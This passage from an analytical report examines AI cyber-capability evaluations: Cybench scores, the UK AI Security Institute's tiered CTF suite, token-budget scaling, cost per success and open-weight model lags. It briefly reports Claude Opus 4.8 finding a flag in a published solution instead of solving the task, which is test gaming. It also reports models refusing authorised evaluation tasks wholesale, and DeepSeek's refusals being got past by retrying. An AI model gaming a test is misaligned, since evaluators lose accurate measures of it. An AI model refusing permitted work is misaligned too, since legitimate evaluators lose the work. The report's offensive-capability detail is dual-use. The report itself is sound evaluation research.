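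In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server and found the flag in a published solution instead. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved the same task in all ten attempts in the US institute's December tests. Milner and colleagues do not say how many other Cybench runs had an unreachable server. Failing such a run would not be evidence of the model's ability or lack of it.

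The different task sets matter less, since the five tasks Anthropic left out could account for at most 12.5 points. The number of attempts should not matter much either, because both figures estimate the chance of success in a single attempt. Milner and colleagues made about one attempt per model and task, and Anthropic averaged over 10 or 30.

Nobody has published an experiment that runs one model in both scaffolds under several spending caps, which would show how much each cause contributes to the gap. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic measured how well its best model does in a set-up built for it, while Milner and colleagues measured how a typical strong model does with an off-the-shelf agent and $3. The first figure is more relevant to a well-funded attacker, and the second to a casual user.

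### What a perfect score can show

Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench tasks it attempted. These must include at least seven of the twelve tasks that took the first human team two hours or more, and at least 17 of the 22 that no model solved in the US institute's tests of December 2024. Whatever the cause, models in Anthropic's set-up went from failing most of this benchmark to solving it reliably in well under two years.

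The score is weaker evidence about tasks the model hasn't seen. Cybench's contests were recent in 2024, but by 2026 the challenges had been public for two to four years. Competition organisers had released detailed solutions, and Zhang and colleagues had published their code, data and run logs. Their paper cited a warning from another benchmark, on which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score in a 2022 final but scored nothing in the 2023 final, which took place after its training cutoff. In the government tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on the UK institute's private tasks than on its public ones. The institute considered this consistent with contamination but highly uncertain, because the tasks were few and differed in kind.

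A correct flag also doesn't prove that an attack succeeded. Milner and colleagues found no adequate evidence of a successful attack for 31% of the Cybench flags in their study. All six of their models recovered the flag for Cybench's hardest task, which had taken people almost 25 hours, because the environment exposed it directly. A leaderboard ranking these models by the hardest task solved would have put all six at the top. Anthropic's models ran in a different environment, so the 31% figure can't be applied to their scores.

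Even if every success is real, a score of 100% does not show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are tied on Cybench, but the same system card reports a clear difference on harder work. On CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. In a test on the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed, Mythos Preview could reliably exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not consistently. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about its newest models, and said it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results.

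## The UK AI Security Institute's four-tier suite: from novice to expert tasks

Cybench is public, and Anthropic's best models now solve every task in it that they attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of about 95 CTF challenges, sorted into four tiers by the experience a person would need to solve them. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tier. No model had solved a task in that tier before April 2025. The model made five attempts at each of about 21 tasks, and AISI allowed it 20 times as many tokens per attempt as in its long-running tests of the lower tiers.

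### The tasks and the tiers

AISI calls these challenges "narrow" tasks because each one tests specific skills in a self-contained set-up. They cover vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular.

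AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a 2025 review of its first two years of testing, says the institute keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. Secrecy also makes it less likely that a model saw the solutions in training, which is an advantage over Cybench, but it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tasks work properly or how a model found a flag.

The suite has grown over time. AISI used 47 challenges in its late-2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The Decoder gives a total of 95 for spring 2026, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives 96. To compare newer models with older ones, AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks:

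| Tier | Experience typically needed | AISI's examples of people at this level | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | Data analysts, engineers | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | Ransomware developers, analysts in security operations centres | 19 |
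| Expert | 10 years or more | Veterans with deep knowledge of both attack and defence | 8 |

The tiers describe the knowledge a person would need to solve the tasks, not measured human success rates. A 73% score on the expert tier does not mean that the model beat 73% of experts or that a typical expert would solve every task.

AISI has defined "apprentice" inconsistently. The summary of its 2025 report equates the level with less than one year of experience, but the same report's glossary gives one to three years, as does the July 2026 post. A model that occasionally solved apprentice tasks in 2023 was therefore working at the level of either a newcomer or someone with up to three years in the job, depending on the definition.

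A task's tier is also a poor guide to how long it would take an expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, reports that only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Yet the same model failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-tier tasks with 50 million tokens, so most of those failures must have been on tasks that would take an expert less than eight hours.

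### The record from 2023 to 2026

AISI began testing frontier models in November 2023. Early on, it used chat-based probing, in which testers question a model in conversation. It then moved on to CTF challenges and later added simulated networks.

The best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. The 2025 report gives these numbers but does not name the models. Its charts plot the best result so far, so a lucky score stays on the line until another model beats it. This may make the figures slightly too high, but the rise from about 10% to 50% is too large for it to explain.

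The first success on an expert task also came in 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, says that no model could complete such tasks before April 2025 and reports a 73% success rate on them for Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that on the lower tiers, where the limit was 2.5 million tokens, the model solved about 85% of apprentice tasks and 95% of technical non-expert tasks.

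AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026. OpenAI's system card for the model also includes figures from AISI's tests before its release. The expert-tier success rates in the three publications are:

| Model | AISI's report on Mythos Preview | AISI's pre-release test, in OpenAI's system card | AISI's report on GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 73% | – | 68.6% |
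| GPT-5.4 | – | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 48.6% |

Only the expert tier still separates the leading models. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of practitioner tasks, and The Decoder reports that by February 2026 at the latest, the leading models could complete all of the basic ones. That seems to conflict with the 85% that Mythos Preview scored on apprentice tasks in April, but the two figures probably come from different token budgets. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on AISI's lower-difficulty tasks in tests that allowed 50 million tokens per attempt.

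### How precise the expert scores are

The margins of error in OpenAI's system card suggest that the expert tier has 21 tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, with a margin of ±12.9 points, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of ±19.8. These figures are consistent with 19 and 15 tasks solved out of 21, if the margins are 95% confidence intervals. All the success rates in the table also correspond to whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts, or five attempts at each of 21 tasks.

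As in the US institute's Cybench tests, the standard error depends on how much results vary between tasks. AISI's 2025 report gives the formula, in which s is the standard deviation of the success rates on individual tasks and n is the number of tasks:

standard error = s / √n

OpenAI gives a margin of ±15.9 points for GPT-5.5's pre-release score of 66.7%. If this is also a 95% interval, the standard error is about 8 points, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's true success rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 51% to 83%.

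The formula counts tasks rather than attempts because attempts at the same task are not independent. If a model has solved a task four times, a fifth success is a little more evidence of its reliability on that task, but almost no evidence about whether it could solve a different one. Treating GPT-5.5's 105 attempts as independent would give a standard error of only 4.6 points. Given how much its results varied between tasks, the 105 attempts provided about as much information as 34 independent ones.

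A rough calculation from the published margins suggests that even unlimited attempts at the same tasks would only reduce GPT-5.5's standard error from about 8 points to 7.5. To halve the error, AISI would need about 84 expert tasks, four times as many as it has.

#### Comparing models on the same tasks

The margins matter less for comparing models on these particular tasks. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 14 points in the pre-release test and by 19 in AISI's later report. Chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain a gap of that size on the same 21 tasks. Whether the lead would hold on other expert tasks is less certain. Finding out would require comparing the models task by task, as with o1 and Claude on Cybench, but AISI has published only averages. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it had to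 read AISI's scores off charts.

The two scores in OpenAI's card show that GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by solving a wider range of tasks, with no clear gain in reliability. GPT-5.5 solved four more tasks at least once than GPT-5.4 did. Each model succeeded in roughly 73–74% of attempts on the tasks it could solve at all.

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview, 71.4% to 68.6%, is much weaker evidence because it is a difference of only three successes in 105 attempts. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 "outperformed" Mythos on CTF tasks, which is true of the averages, but The Decoder pointed out that the gap was within the margin of error.

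#### Why Mythos Preview has two scores

Mythos Preview scored 73% in AISI's first report and 68.6% in the report on GPT-5.5. AISI does not appear to have published an explanation.

A change of model version is unlikely to explain the difference between the two CTF scores. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. According to its May post, this checkpoint performed better than the old one but had not been used in earlier AISI reports. Epoch AI also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, but does not address the two CTF scores. If both April reports used the early version, their scores probably understate what the partners' version could do.

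AISI may have changed some tasks, corrected its grading or run the test again. A new run alone could explain Mythos Preview's drop from 73% to 68.6%. If the model's results vary between attempts about as much as GPT-5.5's, the difference between two complete runs on the same 21 tasks would have a standard error of 4 or 5 points, which is about the size of the drop. GPT-5.5's score rose by a similar amount, from 66.7% before release to 71.4% afterwards, and the two changes together reversed the order of the models.

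The safest conclusion is that both models succeeded in roughly 70% of attempts at AISI's expert tasks in spring 2026. The data do not show which was better.

### How large was the jump?

AISI's results seem to show the success rate on expert-level tasks rising from zero to 73% in about a year. Better models surely explain part of the rise, but the test conditions also changed.

The largest known change is in the token budget. AISI's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview charts the two lower tiers with models going back to November 2022 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It charts the practitioner and expert tiers separately, with models from August 2025 onward and a limit of 50 million. AISI adopted the larger budget after finding that newer models kept solving more tasks as their token limits rose. The 2025 report charts earlier models on all four tiers but does not state a token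 limit for those results. If AISI tested the models of early 2025 at 2.5 million tokens, the zero and the 73% are not directly comparable.

The effect of a larger budget on those older models is hard to guess. AISI says that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, so an early-2025 model might have used 50 million tokens and still solved no expert tasks. The jump would then be about as large as it looks. But the older models might have solved a few expert tasks with that budget, which would put the first success earlier than April 2025. AISI could settle this by rerunning two or three of them at 50 million tokens.

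The set of tasks probably changed too. The subset used for comparisons over time has eight expert tasks, while the full suite seems to have 21. If the eight are the older tasks, most of the expert tier is new, and the 73% depends mainly on tasks that the early models may never have attempted. The newer tasks could be easier or harder than the old ones.

AISI also reduced the number of attempts per task, from ten for models up to Claude Opus 4 to five for GPT-5 and later models. Fewer attempts make an average success rate noisier but don't bias it. They do make a model less likely to reach a milestone such as "the first model to complete any expert-level task", because it has fewer chances to succeed once.

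Finally, the scaffold affects the scores. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the agent around a leading model, mainly its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points at the same 2.5-million-token limit. To reach a success rate of 25%, the improved agent needed about 13% of the tokens the original used. According to the text of AISI's report, the gain was measured on the same tasks used for tuning, but according to the chart's caption, the tuning took place on a separate set. If the text is right, tuning may have inflated the gain, as it may have in Palisade's InterCode-CTF experiments.

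Comparisons made under the same conditions are more reliable. In the same AISI report, GPT-5.5 scored 19 points higher on expert tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, with both limited to 50 million tokens. The apprentice results are better evidence of fast progress than the better-known expert score. The best success rate on apprentice tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025 and about 85% in April 2026. In AISI's April 2026 chart for this tier, every model since November 2022 has the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget is unlikely to explain the rise, although new tasks and better scaffolds may have contributed.

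### Open-weight models in July 2026

The suite also lets AISI measure how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of the leading closed models. A closed model's developer can monitor its use and block some requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without those controls. The delay is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without restrictions.

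For its July 2026 comparison, AISI used the 70-task subset, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Clark places DeepSeek somewhat lower, between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, which would put it five to about eight months behind.

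AISI estimates that open models trail by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's results on the narrow tasks, and the 7-month figure comes from its results on simulated networks, where it got only as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek did worse on the networks and fell below a model released seven months earlier, so the 4-to-7-month range describes only the best open model.

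AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the February models in all four tiers. The evidence is weak for the expert tier, because the subset has only eight expert tasks. If results vary between tasks as much as they did for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, the standard error for a single model would be between 13 and 16 points. The overall comparison is stronger because it covers 70 tasks. When AISI repeated it on the full suite with 50 million tokens per attempt, each open model still matched the same closed models. The token budget therefore affects the gap between open and closed models less than it affects the absolute scores.

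A gap measured in months can mislead when progress is uneven. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, but by June its competitors included Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI describes as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. An open model can therefore get closer to the frontier of four months earlier while falling further behind the current one. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

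#### What the models cost

The open models were also much cheaper. AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair had solved on every attempt:

| Pair | Closed model, cost per task | Open model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek cost about one forty-fifth as much as the closed model it matched. That difference could matter more than a few months' delay to an attacker who can retry freely, because the money spent on one Opus 4.5 success would pay for dozens of DeepSeek attempts.

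These figures cover only tasks that both models always solve, which are likely to be among the easier ones. On harder tasks, the cost per success would have to include failed attempts, and a cheap model that fails often could lose much of its advantage. AISI based the costs on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. AISI also does not say whether the cost per task covers one attempt or all five.

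AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks its comparison slightly underestimates them. DeepSeek also refused some tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

#### Results since July

AISI planned to run the same comparison on Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, once its developer released the weights. The first government assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), did not include the narrow suite. The two institutes say that the way the model was hosted limited them to a small selection of tests. They used one simulated network and ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both but remained well behind the leading closed models. This suggests it would also beat GLM-5.2 on the narrow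 tasks, but there is no score to compare with the July results.

AISI does not appear to have published a newer result on the narrow suite. Its most recent cyber report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), concerns a simulated network with stronger security controls. The narrow suite may have little left to measure at this level, since GPT-5.5, an earlier model, had already solved 19 of the 21 expert tasks at least once in April.

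## The token-budget experiment by AISI and Irregular

AISI's 50-million-token limit for its hardest CTF tasks came from an experiment with the security company Irregular, published in March 2026. AISI and Irregular gave recent models 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators usually allow. Success rates kept rising as the budget grew, and the models solved some tasks for the first time. Evaluators still have to decide how much to spend, because long runs are expensive and make little difference on some other kinds of task.

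### Why small budgets once seemed enough

Evaluators cap turns, tokens, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. A cap has little effect on the result if the model stops making progress before reaching it. For years this was normal, and larger budgets mostly made tests more expensive. According to AISI and Irregular, many earlier models stalled quickly because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks.

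Older CTF results fit that description. GPT-4 on InterCode-CTF and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench both gained little or nothing from the later part of their runs. These results gave evaluators good reason to spend money on more tasks instead of longer runs. The main evidence that longer runs might help came from OpenAI's o1, which in December 2024 kept solving Cybench tasks past the point where other models had levelled off.

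### How the experiment worked

AISI and Irregular each tested frontier models from November 2025 and earlier on a subset of their own private tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that the company also designs its tasks to avoid overlap with public challenges.

AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model could hold that much text in its context window, so AISI used compaction, which shortens the older history, and Irregular used a similar method. McFadyen and colleagues report ten attempts per task for AISI's part of the experiment.

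One long run can supply the results for every smaller budget. The evaluator records how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, and then counts the successes that came within any given limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the success rate at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (number of attempts that succeeded within t tokens) / N

where N is the number of attempts. An attempt that never succeeds still counts in N. The resulting curve can't go down, so the useful information is how steeply it rises and where it flattens.

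This method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap, which isn't always true. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own, reminds its agents to submit when their tokens are running out, and some of its curves jump at the end as a result. The problem should be smaller in a CTF, where a rushed guess at the flag is almost certain to fail.

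### What the extra tokens achieved

Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in a suite of 71. In a July 2026 follow-up, AISI reported that the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

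The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI and Irregular illustrate the possible effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. These figures are an example, not a measurement, but they show what this kind of scaling implies. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes log₂(25), or about 4.6, doublings. A gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings is about 5.4 points each:

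success rate (%) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget / 2 million)

The same 5.4-point gain takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt in the first doubling of the token budget, but 25 million in the last, from 25 million to 50 million.

The line would reach 100% after another 13 doublings, at about 400 billion tokens per attempt, and it falls below zero at budgets under about 1 million tokens. Success rates must stay between 0% and 100%, so the real curve has to bend at both ends. The straight stretch in the middle doesn't show where the upper bend will come.

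The task lengths in the suite may explain much of the pattern. AISI found that the tokens a task needs follow a power law in the time it takes a person, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If a suite has about as many tasks between one and two hours as between two and four, each doubling of the budget brings a similar number of new tasks within reach. The slope would then depend on the choice of tasks as well as on the model, and a suite of mostly short tasks would level off early even for a very capable agent.

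AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same logarithmic pattern on simulated networks.

#### Were all the models still improving?

McFadyen and colleagues later examined AISI's results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, each with five attempts at 71 CTF tasks. They found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

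Their test for "still improving" is easy to pass, however. A model passes if its success rate rises by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget between 25 million and 50 million tokens. That range is a single doubling, so the required gain is only 0.3 points, and two additional successes in that range are enough with 355 attempts per model. The result shows that none of the ten models has a completely flat curve, but a model that passes may have very little left to gain.

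The ten models include OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and GPT-5, from August. These older models could use some of the extra budget too, so the change in November 2025 was probably one of degree rather than a sudden shift.

McFadyen and colleagues also divided progress between model generations into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its attempts. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and *efficiency* is how few output tokens it needs for them. On the CTF tasks, newer models improved on all three, and the gains in reach and reliability were concentrated on the harder tasks. A newer model may therefore need less budget than its predecessor on a task both can solve, yet benefit more from a large budget across the whole suite. However, AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on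 the suite.

It is less clear whether newer models also gain more from each additional token. AISI says they turn extra compute into larger gains. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that the largest useful token budget grows over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Both can be right, since newer models can start from a higher level of performance and keep improving over more tokens without gaining more per token.

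#### What the experiment could not separate

AISI and Irregular acknowledge that they had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and larger samples could shift the curves and the points where they flatten. They also could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. Old and new models gained different amounts with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the model matters. But AISI and Irregular did not report a comparison without compaction, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on it.

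### Cost per success

AISI paid about $10 on average for a 50-million-token attempt, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to as much as $20 on medium and most hard ones, and came close to $100 on a few of the hardest. Most of an evaluation's cost comes from the number of tasks and repeats.

Irregular proposes *cost per success* as a way to judge whether an attack is affordable. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, which is the same as the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two real examples from tests of a leading model:

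| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge with a 1.7% success rate and a price of $224 as practically solved. Most readers would take the success rate alone as a sign that the model can't do the task.

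That is too strong a claim for numbers this uncertain. One success in 24 attempts would give a success rate of 4.16%. If that is the source of the figure, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

#### Why it falls and then rises

With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, and the cost per success is high because it includes the cost of all the failures. As the budget grows, more attempts find the flag and the cost per success falls. It later rises again, because most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong or that face a problem the model can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this dip in cost per success on their difficult challenges, and suggest that evaluators use it to choose a budget.

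The second challenge in the table seems to be well past the dip. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while the average run cost $40.18, because failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 turns. If every successful run had cost less than $10, stopping all runs at $10 would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $240 or less.

The budget with the lowest cost per success may not be the one that best shows what a model can do. Suppose a short run costs $0.50 and succeeds 5% of the time, while a long run costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. Each success then costs $10 on average with short runs and about $33 with long ones. An attacker who would accept any success should use short runs, but an evaluator who used only short runs would miss most of what the model can do.

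The formula from the 5%-to-30% illustration leads to the same conclusion. If the cost of a run were proportional to its token budget, the cost per success would be lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the success rate is only 8%. In practice, costs rise more slowly than the budget because successful runs stop early, so the lowest cost per success would probably come at a larger budget.

An average over many tasks can also mislead the attacker in this example. The 5% might come entirely from a few easy tasks that the model always solves. Repeating short runs on a task that needs 20 million tokens would then cost money without ever producing a success. Cost per success is most useful when the evaluator calculates it for each task.

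### Spending caps on Cybench

*Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 study, applied the same reasoning to public tasks. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer ran models three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, with a cap of $2.10 per attempt on most challenges, then rescored the completed runs with a cap of $0.80. The agents had no information about their budgets, so they could not adjust their pace to either limit.

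| Model | Success within $0.80 | Success within $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

GPT-5.5 gained little from the higher limit because it had solved most of its tasks before spending $0.80. DeepSeek V4 Flash's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 shrank from about 20 points under the lower limit to 12 under the higher one. DeepSeek kept solving tasks after more than 800 tool calls, while most models had levelled off within about 50. Because its tokens were cheap, it could make up for weaker individual steps by taking many of them.

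The study calculates "cost per solve" by dividing the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round, which makes it three times as high as Irregular's metric. By Irregular's definition, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.39 per success.

For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average cost per success rose from about $0.34 with the lower cap to $0.48 with the higher one, but the additional successes cost much more than that average. The higher cap produced about 12 more successes in 117 attempts for another $18.45, or roughly $1.50 per extra success. An evaluator who stopped at the budget with the lowest average cost per success would have missed them.

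Milner and colleagues found a median of 36% on Cybench with a $3 cap, but four of their six models scored between 72% and 94% in *Beyond Success Rate* with $2.10 per attempt. The scaffold and test environment therefore probably explain more of the low median than the spending cap does. The comparison is imperfect because Kassianik and colleagues allowed three submissions per attempt and the two teams may have paid different prices for repeated text.

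A larger budget does not help when a model refuses the task. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the evaluators' account, it scored 87.2%. Other conditions may have changed between the two runs, but the first score was clearly a poor measure of what the model could do.

### Where larger budgets did little

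The strongest contrary evidence comes from software engineering. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, mostly on software tasks, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that raising Claude Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time.

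Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the ten models still improving on AISI's CTF tasks at 50 million tokens. The difference between its AISI and METR results suggests that the tasks matter, but METR also used a different scaffold and measure of performance. METR's scaffolds may also use tokens differently. The one it chose for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used more tokens per action than usual, and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse.

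Software tasks do benefit from more compute, up to a point. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. But McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 16 million to 30 million tokens, at the top of the range evaluators already use, added only 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects. Typical budgets may have been closer to sufficient for software tasks than for cyber tasks.

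AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. CTFs are especially well suited to this because finding the flag confirms success. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agent also learned whether it had completed the task. This feedback is reasonable for modelling an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but other kinds of cyber work provide less of it.

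In *Beyond Success Rate*, for example, agents also did defensive investigation, using security logs to answer questions about recorded attacks. Doubling the spending cap for DeepSeek V4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent often spent the extra money on more searches after it had missed the important piece of evidence.

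*CTFExplorer* (2026) tested two models as agents on web CTF challenges with multiple targets and found that neither a larger budget nor a higher limit on the number of agents consistently improved results. Agents that had gone off track tended to use more of the budget or start additional agents without reconsidering their earlier ideas. This setup differs from AISI's single long attempts, so the finding doesn't directly contradict AISI's scaling result, but it does show that a large budget helps only if the agent can use it well.

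### How large should the budget be?

The case for large budgets is strongest when a score will inform a safety decision. If a developer adds safeguards at a certain level of ability, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens may look safely below that level but cross it with 50 million. At AISI's average of $10 per run, even an individual criminal could afford the longer attempt. As prices fall, such budgets will become more accessible, and a cap that seems large at a model's release may look small a year later.

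Readers often can't correct for a low cap because it wasn't reported. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study, most of which were not cyber benchmarks. Forty-two sources did not report a token limit, and 57 did not report a spending limit.

There are also good reasons to keep the budget fixed and fairly small. Comparing a 2024 score at 2 million tokens with a 2026 score at 50 million doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better models, which is one reason AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token cap in its trend series.

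Cost matters more to evaluators than the average of $10 per run suggests. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks is 355 runs, or about $3,550 per model, and testing ten models would cost about $35,500. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run. Longer runs also don't add expert tasks, and the small number of these tasks is the main source of uncertainty in AISI's expert scores. Some of the money might be better spent on building more of them.

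Evaluators can largely solve the comparability problem by publishing the full curve of scores against token budget, since one long run also supplies the scores at lower budgets. Readers can then compare models at any budget the curves have in common. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. This works only if the older models have also had long runs, and many have not.

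AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether larger budgets still extend what a model can do. It is also working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. Both are difficult when only a few late successes separate a flat success curve from a rising one. Forecasting also requires estimating where the curve will bend, which short runs may not show.

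Evaluators must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. There is decent evidence that length mattered for the 8% of AISI's tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens, since no attempt at them found the flag within the first 10 million. But on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten attempts of 1 million tokens solved 72% of tasks, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, while one attempt of 10 million solved 66%. The advantage of short attempts was smaller for newer models, and the comparison did not include CTFs.

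The right budget also depends on the attacker. Someone scanning thousands of systems can accept a low success rate and cares mainly about cost per success. A state-backed group that must break into one well-defended system without being noticed may get only a few tries, so it needs a high success rate, and it can pay for long attempts. A failure after $10,000 is much better evidence of a real limit than a failure after $2, so Irregular recommends that evaluators report how much they spent on any challenge a model never solved, including the cost of tools and human help.

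## OpenAI's release tests and Irregular's private challenges

OpenAI tests its models on CTF challenges before release and uses the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs. The reported score rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the test because newer models had saturated it. Irregular tests OpenAI's models on private challenges, including a suite built from real software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of that suite.

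### OpenAI's competition tasks

In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 100 challenges from public competitions. An in-house expert had sorted them into high-school, college and professional levels. Every college and professional challenge requires at least two linked exploitation steps and can't be solved by copying a textbook example. OpenAI had revised the set in July, adding newer challenges and removing trivial ones. From November, it reported results only for the professional level.

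The agent works on a Linux machine with common security tools and makes 16 attempts at each challenge. OpenAI reports pass@12, which is a generous measure. Under the standard formula, one success in 16 attempts gives a challenge a score of

1 − C(15, 12) / C(16, 12) = 75%

and two successes give it 95%. A model could therefore score 76% by solving about three-quarters of the challenges every time, or by solving every challenge in only about 7% of its attempts. The measure may be even more generous than that. OpenAI says it takes pass@12 over the "best set of rollouts" (attempts), and if this means choosing the 12 best attempts out of 16, a single success earns full credit.

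### Was the rise from 27% to 76% a fair comparison?

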